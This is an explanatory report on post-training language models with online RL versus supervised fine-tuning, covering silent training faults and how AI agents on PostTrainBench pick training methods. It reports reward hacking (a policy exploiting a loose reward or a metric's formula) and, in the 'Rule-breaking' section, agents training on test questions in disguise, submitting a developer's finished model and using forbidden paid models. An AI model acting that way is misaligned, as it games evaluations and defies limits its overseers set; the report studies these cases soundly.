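Importance sampling fails when a few tokens carry most of the weight. To detect this, Li and colleagues track the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared importance ratio. If nine tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and a tenth has a ratio of 5.5, the average ratio is still 1, but the effective sample size is only 0.31, so the ten tokens count as about three. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and the importance-sampling run moved away from normal training from then on. Part of their fix is to send the engine new model weights whenever the effective sample size drops below one half.

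Rollouts rarely get that old in real systems. Kang and colleagues compared their method, which uses only fresh rollouts, with one in which rollouts can lag by one update. On coding and terminal tasks, the method with the lag scored 1.27 to 2.47 percentage points lower after the same number of GPU-hours. Part of the difference may come from how many updates each system completed in that time.

A bug can also cause the lag. Verma describes a fault in TRL, another popular RL library, in which the new weights never reached the inference engine after it woke from a memory-saving sleep mode. The run continued without a warning, and the reward stayed flat.

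A unit test can catch a weight transfer that never happens by changing the weights and checking that the engine's output changes. This kind of test can't catch an excessive delay, because the delay is a setting whose right value depends on the task. Someone looking at a single final score also wouldn't notice that it was two points lower than it could have been.

### Quick actions crowd out slow ones

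Time can distort training even when every token and weight is right. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* studies policies that write programs for Kaggle competitions, where one program may finish in a second and another may take an hour. If many copies of the policy work in parallel and the trainer uses results as they arrive, the number of samples of an action x in a period T is roughly

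n(x) = π(x)·T / Δt(x)

where π(x) is the probability of choosing the action and Δt(x) is how long it takes to run. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write a program that runs for one second and a better one that runs for sixty. The quick program then contributes about sixty times as many samples. If both have positive advantages, the update favours the quick one, which makes it more common in the next round.

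This happened in the competition about requests for free pizza. The average run time of the policy's programs fell sharply during training, and the policy settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Other programs scored higher but took longer.

The correction multiplies each update by the action's duration, so that Δt cancels out, and divides by the average duration in the batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. With this change, the policy found slower but better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The full system trained a 3-billion-parameter model that beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% over 12 competitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much larger but received no training on the tasks. The 22% gain can't be attributed to the duration correction alone, because the system also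 gave partial credit for unfinished programs and asked the policy to improve its earlier solutions. Run times still tended to shrink with the correction. The correction also can't help a program that always exceeds the time limit, because there is no successful sample to give more weight to.

Unit tests and held-out evaluation are nearly useless for detecting this fault. The unit tests pass because each function in the loop works as intended. The held-out score of 0.64 looks respectable because it beat some much larger models and is close to the full system's best of 0.663. Someone would have to plot run time against training step to find the fault, and they would have little reason to do that unless they already suspected it.

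### Collapse into repetition

A policy that learns from its own output can also lose variety until that output offers little to learn from. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In two of the games, success rose early and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. In a gambling game, the policy's early responses contained varied reasoning about which option would pay more, but later ones repeated the same phrases. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap".

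The average reward is a late sign of collapse. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards under PPO dropped sharply at step 40, but the average did not collapse until step 90. In the gambling game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average kept rising until step 120. Sudden jumps in the size of the updates came even later, and the runs rarely recovered after them.

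GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards, so Wang and colleagues' fix was to keep only the starting states on which the policy's results varied most. In Frozen Lake under PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it throughout the run. GRPO benefited less. The experiments used tiny models on toy tasks, and the WebShop runs did not collapse, so the finding may not hold for larger models that start out competent.

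Some collapses are easier to notice. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model began to write malformed tool calls after about 40 steps, and these crashed the training program, so the engineers knew at once where to look. They changed the code to end such rollouts early and count them as format violations.

Unit tests cannot detect the Echo Trap because it arises over the course of a training run, not within any single function. A held-out score would clearly show that the policy had collapsed, but not whether the cause was the Echo Trap, a rounding mismatch or stale weights, since each can make the reward rise and then fall.

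### A reward that is too easy to earn

Suppose the scoring code for the apple task checks that the apple is in the fridge but not that it is hot. The policy soon learns to skip the microwave. Its reward climbs towards 1 faster than it would under the correct rule, so the reward curve looks excellent.

Real cases are often less obvious. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another common pattern, a policy that earns some reward for correct formatting reaches the maximum format score while its answers remain wrong. Verma's main remedy is to reward formatting and similar extras only when the answer is correct. For a web agent, the reward should depend on whether the form contains the right values, not merely on whether the agent submitted it.

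One case from the Kaggle experiments in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* is harder to judge. In this competition, a program must pick out the phrase in a tweet that conveys its sentiment, and is scored on how much its phrase overlaps with the correct one. The policy settled on programs that coded the overlap formula directly and used it to search each tweet for the best phrase, without training any model. The researchers regard this as exploiting the metric. One could also say that the policy did exactly what it was rewarded for, and that the reward didn't capture what the researchers wanted.

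A held-out score can be misleading here. If the grader uses the same loose rule on new tasks, the policy that skips the microwave will get a nearly perfect score. In the tweet competition, the reward was the test-set score, so there was no separate measure to check it against. Only a different, stricter check can reveal this fault. An engineer could write a unit test that gives the scoring code a trajectory with a cold apple and expects a reward of 0, but an engineer who thought of that case would probably have written the reward correctly.

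### Supervised training has silent bugs too

A sceptic could object that these problems are not specific to RL, since supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also fail silently. If the examples in an SFT dataset lack the end-of-text token, the model never learns to stop, although its loss falls as usual. Verma describes a worse case, in which the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that TRL uses to find the model's responses. In some versions of the library, training only on those responses produces an empty mask. The program runs and the loss curve can look plausible, but the model learns nothing useful.

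The objection is right about masks and tokens, where the same mistakes occur in both SFT and online RL. But they are easier to find in SFT because the engineer can read the exact tokens in the fixed dataset before the run starts. In online RL, the model generates the data during training, so fixing a mistake also changes the data.

Online RL also lets an error increase itself. Li and colleagues separated the two sources of mismatch in their experiments. The part due to arithmetic in a low-precision engine stayed at about 0.02 per token in log-probability throughout training. The part due to stale weights grew by two orders of magnitude. They describe the growth with a simple equation:

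Δ(k+1) = Δ(k) + η·(g(k) + b(k))

Δ(k) is the total change in the weights since the engine last received a copy, η is the learning rate, g(k) is the correct update and b(k) is the error added to it. b(k) grows roughly in proportion to Δ(k), so a biased step moves the trainer's weights further from the engine's, which makes the next step more biased. If each step adds one unit of error, the total after 40 steps is 40, but it is about 443 if each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%.

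Their runs were too short to show whether a constant error is harmless in the long term, and the VeXact comparison suggests it is not, since that run degraded only after 280 steps. The distinction still helps sort the faults. A missing end-of-text token spoils each SFT update in much the same way, while duration bias, the Echo Trap and a loose reward all change what the policy does next and therefore what it learns from.

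A capable agent could handle any of these faults. Several have public bug reports, many of which Verma cites by number, so an agent with web access could find the fix quickly once it suspected the cause. But it would first have to doubt a run that appeared to be working. MLE-bench tasks require some of this caution, because labels leaked into the training data can make a validation score misleadingly high. SWE-bench tasks require less, since each begins with a description of what needs to change.

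## When is supervised fine-tuning enough, and when does a task need live rollouts?

A live loop can fail in many ways without raising an error, so an engineer who can get the same result with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has good reason to skip the loop. If SFT were enough for every task, it would hardly matter whether an agent could engineer online RL. The argument against static benchmarks therefore depends on there being tasks that SFT can't solve, or that take far more resources to solve with SFT than with online RL.

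The classic reason to expect that some tasks need live rollouts comes from research on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. SFT on an expert's trajectories is the simplest form of imitation learning.

### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a model meets in use resemble those in its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how this assumption fails when a policy learns from an expert's actions and then acts on its own. The policy's actions determine which situations it meets later, so after one mistake it may face a situation that is missing from the training data because the expert never got into it. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake.

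Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a simple form. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability e in the situations the expert reaches. Then

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + e·T²

The first mistake has a probability of about e at each of T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about eT². This bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the number grows with the square of the task's length.

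If a policy has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, about 90% of its 5-step runs contain no mistake (0.98⁵), but only about 55% of its 30-step runs do (0.98³⁰). If the first mistake ruins every step from then on, the policy loses an average of 0.3 steps in the short task and 7.7 in the long one, so making the task six times as long makes the loss about 26 times as large.

Reversible mistakes do much less damage. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If e is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most u·e·T. Opening the wrong drawer in the apple task wastes a command or two, so u is small. With u = 1, the 30-step policy loses at most 0.6 steps. But a web agent that emails the wrong person cannot take the message back. When mistakes are permanent,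 u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

An expert's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help a policy that hasn't learned to do the same. If the policy notices and undoes four in five of its mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and about 89% of 30-step runs succeed instead of 55%. Demonstrations by an expert who never errs contain no examples of recovery, but an engineer can add trajectories in which the expert makes a mistake and then fixes it. Training on those is still SFT.

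The quadratic bound also makes SFT look worse than it has to be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the log loss, which is the loss SFT uses, instead of a count of wrong actions. The log loss adds up over a whole trajectory, so a low value limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the policy falls short of the expert by at most about

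R·log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, and R is the largest total reward in an episode. Episode length does not appear in the formula. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 whether the task takes 5 steps or 500. Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, having an expert answer questions during training cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, policies trained to copy the expert did no worse as the episodes got longer.

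The proof requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a model with 8 billion parameters copies a much larger one. Language models also usually sample their tokens at random, and when the expert is random in this way, the performance gap can again grow quadratically if every step carries its own reward. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found direct evidence of drift in language-model agents. It converted trajectories into numerical representations, and the mismatch with the expert's data grew over the course of a trajectory. Compounding error is a real risk for SFT on long tasks, but the theory does not imply that SFT must fail on them.

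### Live rollouts without a reward

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that does not use RL. It first trains a policy on the expert's trajectories. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. This lowers the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, which is what the better bound requires.

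DAgger is a closed loop because each update changes the situations collected in the next round. But it needs an expert who can answer at any point, and it doesn't need a reward. The theorem therefore supports the claim that some tasks need live rollouts, but it doesn't show that they need RL.

Several recent methods use a stronger language model as the expert. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) lets student and teacher take turns within a trajectory and trains the student on the teacher's labels. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved consistently on held-out software tasks. In the expert-corrections method, the student starts a trajectory and the expert finishes it, so the dataset includes examples of how to continue from the student's own mistakes.

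In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole trajectory and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an on-device model, describes a pipeline of SFT, then on-policy distillation, then RL. *ATOD* (2026) applied distillation to ALFWorld, the household simulator, and found that late in an episode the student's probabilities can be close to the teacher's even though the student has not learned what to do there. The size of the gap between their probabilities is therefore an unreliable guide to where the student needs help.

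An engineer who builds one of these systems has to write most of an RL loop, but not the reward or the code that turns it into advantages.

### How far offline training has gone

The most direct case against online RL comes from research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent without online RL. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 trajectories collected from proprietary models and filtered for correct answers. The fine-tuned model then attempted tasks several times, and a judge model scored the attempts. The team used the best and worst attempts to build 21,000 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better trajectory in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

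OffSeeker scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult search questions in Chinese. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and was trained with online RL, scored 25.5. SFT accounts for most of OffSeeker's performance, since DPO added only about 2 points on average across six benchmarks. OffSeeker's closest competitor of the same size, WebExplorer-8B, was also trained with online RL, and each model scored higher on three of the six benchmarks.

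Zhou and colleagues also ran 50 steps of GRPO to measure what online RL would cost. The search fees came to about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They report zero extra search fees for their offline training, but producing the 33,000 demonstrations also required live searches. The trajectories they kept average 11.2 tool calls per question, or roughly 370,000 calls in total. Whoever builds the dataset pays for these searches once, and because this dataset is public, other engineers can train on it without paying for them again.

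It is less clear whether OffSeeker shows that online RL is unnecessary, because in Zhou and colleagues' results table, adding RL after SFT helped one rival model a great deal and another almost not at all. WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English version. DeepDive-9B went from 15.7 to 15.1 and from 5.6 to 6.3 on the same two benchmarks, for an estimated $4,300 or more in search fees. OffSeeker does show that a model trained on a large, good dataset can match some models trained with RL.

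Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, trained offline because fresh rollouts were too slow. Their benchmark has 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A grading agent checks the resulting files against a rubric that averages 150 criteria. The team collected 16 rollouts per task from each of two Qwen 3 models and never refreshed them. They trained on the rollouts from 80 tasks and tested on the other 20. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 1% of the weighted criteria to 13% with a variant of GRPO and 11% with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 12% with the GRPO variant and 14% with DPO.

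This was offline RL rather than SFT, because the models learned from their own scored attempts, including bad ones, and had no expert to copy. The gains are large relative to the starting point, but Lau and colleagues treat 80% as the threshold for acceptable work. With only 20 test tasks and a single split, the differences between the two methods mean little. The experiment had no online arm, so it can't show how much performance the models lost by training on frozen data.

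An engineer might accept that loss to save time. Generating the pool for the smaller model took about 35 hours on a server with eight high-end GPUs, including about 28 hours for the training tasks. Training made 20 passes over the data, so generating fresh rollouts for every pass would have taken about 560 hours, or more than three weeks. For the larger model, it would have taken about four months.

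SFT also does well on a broader range of agent tasks. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026), the OpenThoughts-Agent project's paper, reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples raised its average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Two other models trained from Qwen3-32B with RL averaged about 27%, but they had only 4,500 training examples each, so the comparison unfairly favours SFT. In the project's own work with an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT followed by RL beat the best single-stage version.

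### What online RL adds

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) skipped SFT and trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with online RL in five kinds of environment. The model's score rose from 1.5 to 50.5 on SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, and from 42 to 89 on TextCraft, a crafting game. The gain on search questions was smaller, from 18.8 to 34.0. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated worlds' clear rules and visible cause and effect, which let a policy learn by trial and error.

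The SciWorld result is surprising because a policy that succeeds 1.5% of the time would produce both successes and failures in only about 11% of groups of eight. Xi and colleagues allow rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, so partial progress may have provided a signal even when no attempt fully succeeded. The result shows that RL can work without a warm-up on demonstrations, but the main results don't include the same model after SFT, so we can't conclude that SFT would have done worse.

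Their experiments also show that long episodes are hard for RL. On the search questions, training with a limit of 10 turns per episode progressed faster at first but then collapsed, while training with a limit of 5 was stable but levelled off. They got the best results by starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training. The choice of RL method also mattered. With a 3-billion-parameter model on TextCraft, GRPO reached 75 and the related method REINFORCE++ reached 28, so the result of a comparison between SFT and "RL" may depend mostly on which RL method is used.

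To find out what RL adds to SFT, one has to apply both to the same model. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026), in *OriGent*, did this for agents that repair bugs in hardware designs. They started from an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and tested each stage on 417 tasks from projects that the training data did not include:

| Stage | Tasks solved | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8% | 24.5 |
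| After SFT | 66.8% | 125.2 |
| After SFT and online GRPO | 74.2% | 222.4 |

The SFT stage used 8,447 trajectories that passed the tests, all from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Cui and colleagues kept the turns where compilation or simulation failed so that the model would learn to recover from errors. SFT supplied 26.0 of the 33.4 points gained. RL added the other 7.4, which is well beyond the noise between runs, since the worst of three test runs after RL solved 305 tasks and the best of three before it solved 285.

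RL seems to have worked partly by making the model more persistent. The average number of turns nearly doubled, and Cui and colleagues call the extra search "central" to the gain, though much of that search went into attempts that still failed. The teacher solves 92.6% of the tasks, so the fine-tuned model still had much to learn by imitation. More demonstrations might have closed some of the same gap, and comparing the model before and after RL can't rule that out.

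*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. The researchers saved copies of a web agent at regular intervals during SFT, switched some of them to RL, and compared the results with those of continued SFT using the same amount of compute. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the runs that switched consistently beat pure SFT, and switching early saved computing time. RL from scratch did poorly because successes were too rare. This is good evidence that after some point, additional compute helps more when used for rollouts than for imitation, at least when demonstrations are costly to produce.

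### Training on the model's own successes

Engineers often use a simpler method that is hard to classify. The model attempts each task several times, a program discards the failures, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the remaining attempts. The engineer can stop there or repeat the process with the improved model.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as SFT weighted by reward, and lists the methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples. The objective is a sum over the successful trajectories τ:

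J = Σ μ(τ)·R(τ)·log π(τ)

Here μ(τ) is how often τ appears in the data, and R(τ) is its reward. In ordinary SFT, every R is 1 and μ does not depend on the model being trained, whereas in filtered self-training μ comes from that model.

The simplest form of online RL scales each trajectory's contribution to the update by its reward. If the reward is 1 or 0, failed trajectories contribute nothing, so the first update after a batch of fresh rollouts moves the model's weights in the same direction as SFT on the successes.

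GRPO makes failed attempts less likely, while filtered self-training ignores them. Filtering also skews the dataset toward easy tasks. A policy that solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will produce nine times as many examples of the first, although it has more to learn from the second. But filtered self-training is stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains that an objective without negative terms has an upper limit, so training can't diverge by pushing the probability of bad trajectories ever lower.

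Researchers do not agree on what to call this. Xi and colleagues classify one such method, AgentEvol, as rejection sampling rather than online RL. Classifying methods by where their data come from seems more useful than classifying them by their loss. A single round is offline training, because the updated model never produces any training data. With many rounds, the model trains on its own recent behaviour, filtered by a reward, and each update changes the next batch, so the process is a slow form of online RL. The DeepSeek experiment with a mathematics model's own correct answers compared these two versions, and the one with fresh answers eventually performed better.

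*LLM4Cov* (2026) falls near the border between supervised fine-tuning and live rollouts. It trains a model to write test programs for hardware designs, and divides SFT into stages with new trajectories in each, so that the data keep up with the student's changing behaviour. An agent that built such a system would have a working closed loop even if its training script called only an SFT library. The system would avoid some of the silent faults of GRPO, because its loss does not compare probabilities computed by two programs, but a loose reward would do just as much damage.

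### The conditions that decide

Some tasks do need live rollouts, but the reason usually depends as much on the engineer's resources, above all demonstrations, as on the task. SFT can deliver most of the gain when there are thousands of verified trajectories, as it did for the hardware agent. An engineer who has no demonstrations, and no stronger model to produce them, can only fine-tune on the target model's own successes.

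The teacher also limits how far imitation can go, because a model seldom does much better than the teacher it copies. A company training the world's best model has no better model to copy, so it has to find improvements by trial and error. But an agent that post-trains a small model usually runs on a far more capable one, so it can write the demonstrations itself if the rules allow it.

Long tasks cause compounding errors in SFT and weak signals and instability in RL, so task length alone doesn't determine which method to use. Live rollouts have the clearest advantage on long tasks where mistakes are reversible but the demonstrations don't show how to reverse them. Even then, on-policy distillation may work as well as RL if a teacher is available.

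RL also requires a reward that a program can check quickly and that the policy cannot get through a shortcut. The household simulator provides one with almost no extra work. For the banking tasks, a grading agent had to open each set of files and work through the rubric, which is one reason the rollouts took so long. If nobody can write a reliable check but experts can demonstrate good work, SFT is the better choice.

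The time limit can outweigh every other consideration. At the 20 to 30 minutes per step that Zhou and colleagues measured, PostTrainBench's ten hours would allow 20 to 30 updates, compared with the 51 that Cui and colleagues ran. The benchmark's tasks have much shorter rollouts than web research, so each step would take less time, but the agent would also need time to build and debug the training loop. SFT on good answers might finish in an hour or two, leaving the remaining time for improving the data.

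Whether SFT is enough therefore depends on the task and its demonstrations, teacher, reward and budget. An agent that chooses SFT under PostTrainBench's conditions may be doing what a good engineer would do, so the choice alone doesn't show that the agent couldn't have built an online RL loop.

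## Which training methods do agents choose when they are free to choose?

PostTrainBench is useful for seeing what agents choose because its prompt gives them "complete freedom" over data sources and training methods. Rank and colleagues give the agent one of four base models, which have had only their initial training on text: Qwen3-1.7B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B (1.7B means 1.7 billion parameters). The agent has to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. AIME 2025 has competition mathematics problems, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and BFCL asks for function calls with exact syntax and arguments. The other two tests are the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard and an easy selection of medical conversations from HealthBench. Another language model grades the responses to these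 two because they have no single right answer.

Pairing four models with seven tests gives 28 tasks. For each task, the agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code, training data or settings. It can run the official scoring script during the task. It may not train on the test questions, change the script, or start from any model except the one it received. Afterwards, a judge agent reads the code. If it finds a violation, the run receives the untrained model's score.

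The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

The official score is the average for the versions that the models' developers post-trained, and the base score is the average for the same models before post-training. The tests are weighted so that closing the whole gap between these two scores on any one test adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. AIME and GPQA, where official post-training raises scores least, therefore carry 45% of the weight together, while BFCL carries 7%.

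### Early gains come mostly from format

In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official versions. When Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the untrained models' prompts, their average rose to 18.1%.

| Test | Weight | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
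|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (easy) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 1 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

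Opus 4.6's lead over the prompted models comes entirely from BFCL, which adds about 5.5 points. On the other six tests together, models given a few examples in the prompt scored slightly higher than models the agent had worked on for up to ten hours. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the prompted models ran without the chat template that the official scoring requires. But it suggests that in most of these tasks the agent had mainly taught the model to do reliably what it could already do when given examples.

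Rank and colleagues' explanation is that base models often know the answer but put it in the wrong format. On GPQA, for example, the questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score 25%, but the untrained models score 8.5% because many of their responses contain no answer that the scoring script can read. Opus 4.6 raised their score to 25.5%, about the same as guessing. This gain contributed 3.8 of the 15.7 points by which Opus 4.6 improved on the untrained average. A model that had learned to give valid answers, but no science, would have gained nearly as much on GPQA.

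SFT suits this kind of repair because the training examples can show the required format directly. The agents' driver models were also trained on many examples of how to do SFT, since it is common on the internet. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach "the 30% range" fairly easily with SFT. They thought getting close to the official versions would probably require distillation (training on a more capable model's outputs), RL, or new methods.

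### What the training scripts contained

Rank and colleagues examined the training scripts that all the agents wrote across every run, test and base model. Every agent used SFT as its main method. None used PPO, and they used a preference-based method, DPO, only once.

Only agents driven by Claude models used online RL, always GRPO and always after an SFT stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. Sonnet sensibly applied it to AIME, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, where a program can check the answer. If the 33% refers to the 28 tasks, Sonnet used GRPO in about nine of the 16 tasks that involve these four benchmarks, which is more than half. Opus used GRPO only on AIME and GSM8K.

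These runs are some evidence that an agent can set up online RL without being told to. But they used the simpler, single-response form and computed the reward by checking the final answer, so the agent didn't have to connect a simulator. A script also doesn't show that the training worked, and Rank and colleagues don't report how much the GRPO stage improved on the results of the SFT stage before it.

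The scores don't settle this either. On HumanEval, Sonnet's models averaged 42.4%, the highest of any agent, against 24.7% for Opus. On the other three tests where it used GRPO, Sonnet did worse than Opus: 3.3% against 5.0% on AIME, 25.7% against 41.0% on GSM8K, and 13.8% against 25.5% on GPQA. But Sonnet ran each task only once, and Opus's GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 19 points. The judge also flagged Opus for contamination in 12 of 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Since a flagged run receives the untrained model's score, these penalties may account for much of Sonnet's lead on HumanEval.

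When an SFT run gave poor results, agents usually revised the data or the settings and ran SFT again. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script per task, and sometimes more, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. For SFT, GPT-5.3 Codex nearly always used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents treat the choice of method as largely settled and focus on data and tuning.

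A lot can go wrong even with SFT. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, where the untrained model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove problems resembling the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run, but the scoring script crashed because a configuration file was missing. After the agent supplied the file, the model scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples, started with 48 minutes left, raised the score to 37.3%. The agent handled both failures well, but each produced an error message, unlike the silent faults that make online RL hard to debug.

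### Rule-breaking

Some agents broke the rules. The judge audited the later-tested agents and raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. In most of these cases, the agent had trained on the test questions, openly or in disguise. In a separate case, an agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. Agents also, though rarely, used a paid model to write training data after being told not to.

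An agent's average falls when the judge catches a violation, because the run counts as if no training had happened, and rises when the judge misses one. The scores therefore measure both how well an agent trains models and how well it follows the rules. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may err in either direction. This problem affects the method audit less, because a run that trained on forbidden data was still an SFT run.

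### From 23% to about 44%

The scores rose quickly after March. Rank and colleagues reported a score of 27.9% for the best agent in the version of the paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The PostTrainBench team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make rule-breaking harder, and version 1.2 in September with new rules for judging the use of outside models. The leading agent scores about 44% on version 1.2, but scores on this version are not comparable with those on the first, so the difference between 23% and 44% is only a rough guide to progress.

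*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports per-test results for some newer agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, reached 36.2% overall. Its models scored 69.5% on GSM8K and 64.0% on HumanEval, far above the untrained models with examples in the prompt, so better formatting can no longer explain most of the gain. On BFCL they scored 94.4%, better than the official versions. About a third of the remaining gap to the official average comes from AIME, where GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 7.5% and the official ones 29.2%. A program can easily check AIME answers, so AIME is one of the tests where RL might help most, if the model first learns enough to solve some problems.

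Agents have therefore passed the 30% range beyond which Rank and colleagues expected other methods to become necessary. The published analyses of how they did so describe more distillation, but they contain no count of RL runs to set beside the one from March. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, ran four driver models through all 28 tasks with the same scaffold and examined what each one did:

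| Driver model | Score | Runs that used a larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 10 |

DeepSeek's agent was the only one well above 30 and relied most on a teacher, which fits the prediction. Four agents are too few to show that distillation was the cause, and DeepSeek's agent also wasted fewer attempts. Nearly half of its completed training runs improved on what came before, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

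Six of DeepSeek's ten distillation runs were on HealthBench or Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 also used distillation in the official runs, but only on these two tests. A stronger model can easily write good medical advice or fiction for a smaller one to copy, but a program can't easily check such text. The agents therefore chose distillation where it had a clear advantage over RL. The rules allow an agent to run another model locally as a teacher. Gao and colleagues worry that this lets an agent raise its score with a relatively simple strategy.

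Their account of the four agents also covers LoRA runs on a few hundred examples, merging several trained models, and SFT of all the weights, but it does not mention RL. If RL had become a major part of the agents' work, an analysis of the agents' strategies would probably have mentioned it, but its absence is much weaker evidence than an audit of every script would be. For now, the claim that agents rarely choose RL rests mainly on evidence from models that were current in March 2026.

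### Teaching an agent to post-train

Agents can also learn post-training from examples, which can raise their PostTrainBench scores without providing new evidence of RL skill. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks, most of them from datasets in recent research papers, and had strong models work on them for up to five hours each. They discarded sessions with poor practice, cheating or no measurable improvement in the target model, then used the remaining 324 for SFT of two smaller driver models.

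The larger model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen, rose from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench, and a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 7.72 to 16.46. Gao and colleagues used a less powerful GPU than the official one and downloaded suitable datasets in advance, so these scores are best compared with their own runs of other models. GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 under the same conditions.

Much of the improvement was in basic competence. Before this training, the 35-billion-parameter agent completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and its final model beat the untrained one in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the model in 26. Gao and colleagues found that the early gains in successful sessions usually came from correcting the training and output format, above all from teaching the model to stop at the end of its answer. This is a different kind of evidence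 for Rank and colleagues' explanation.

An agent trained on these recordings also learns the habits of the agents that made them. Sessions on difficult mathematics rarely improved the target model, so the filter removed most of them, and Gao and colleagues think this is why their agent remained weak on AIME. Their recordings contained no examples of distillation for tests like Arena-Hard, and the agent did not learn to use it there. An agent trained on sessions that rarely use RL would presumably rarely use it either, even if it could have learned the method well from other examples.

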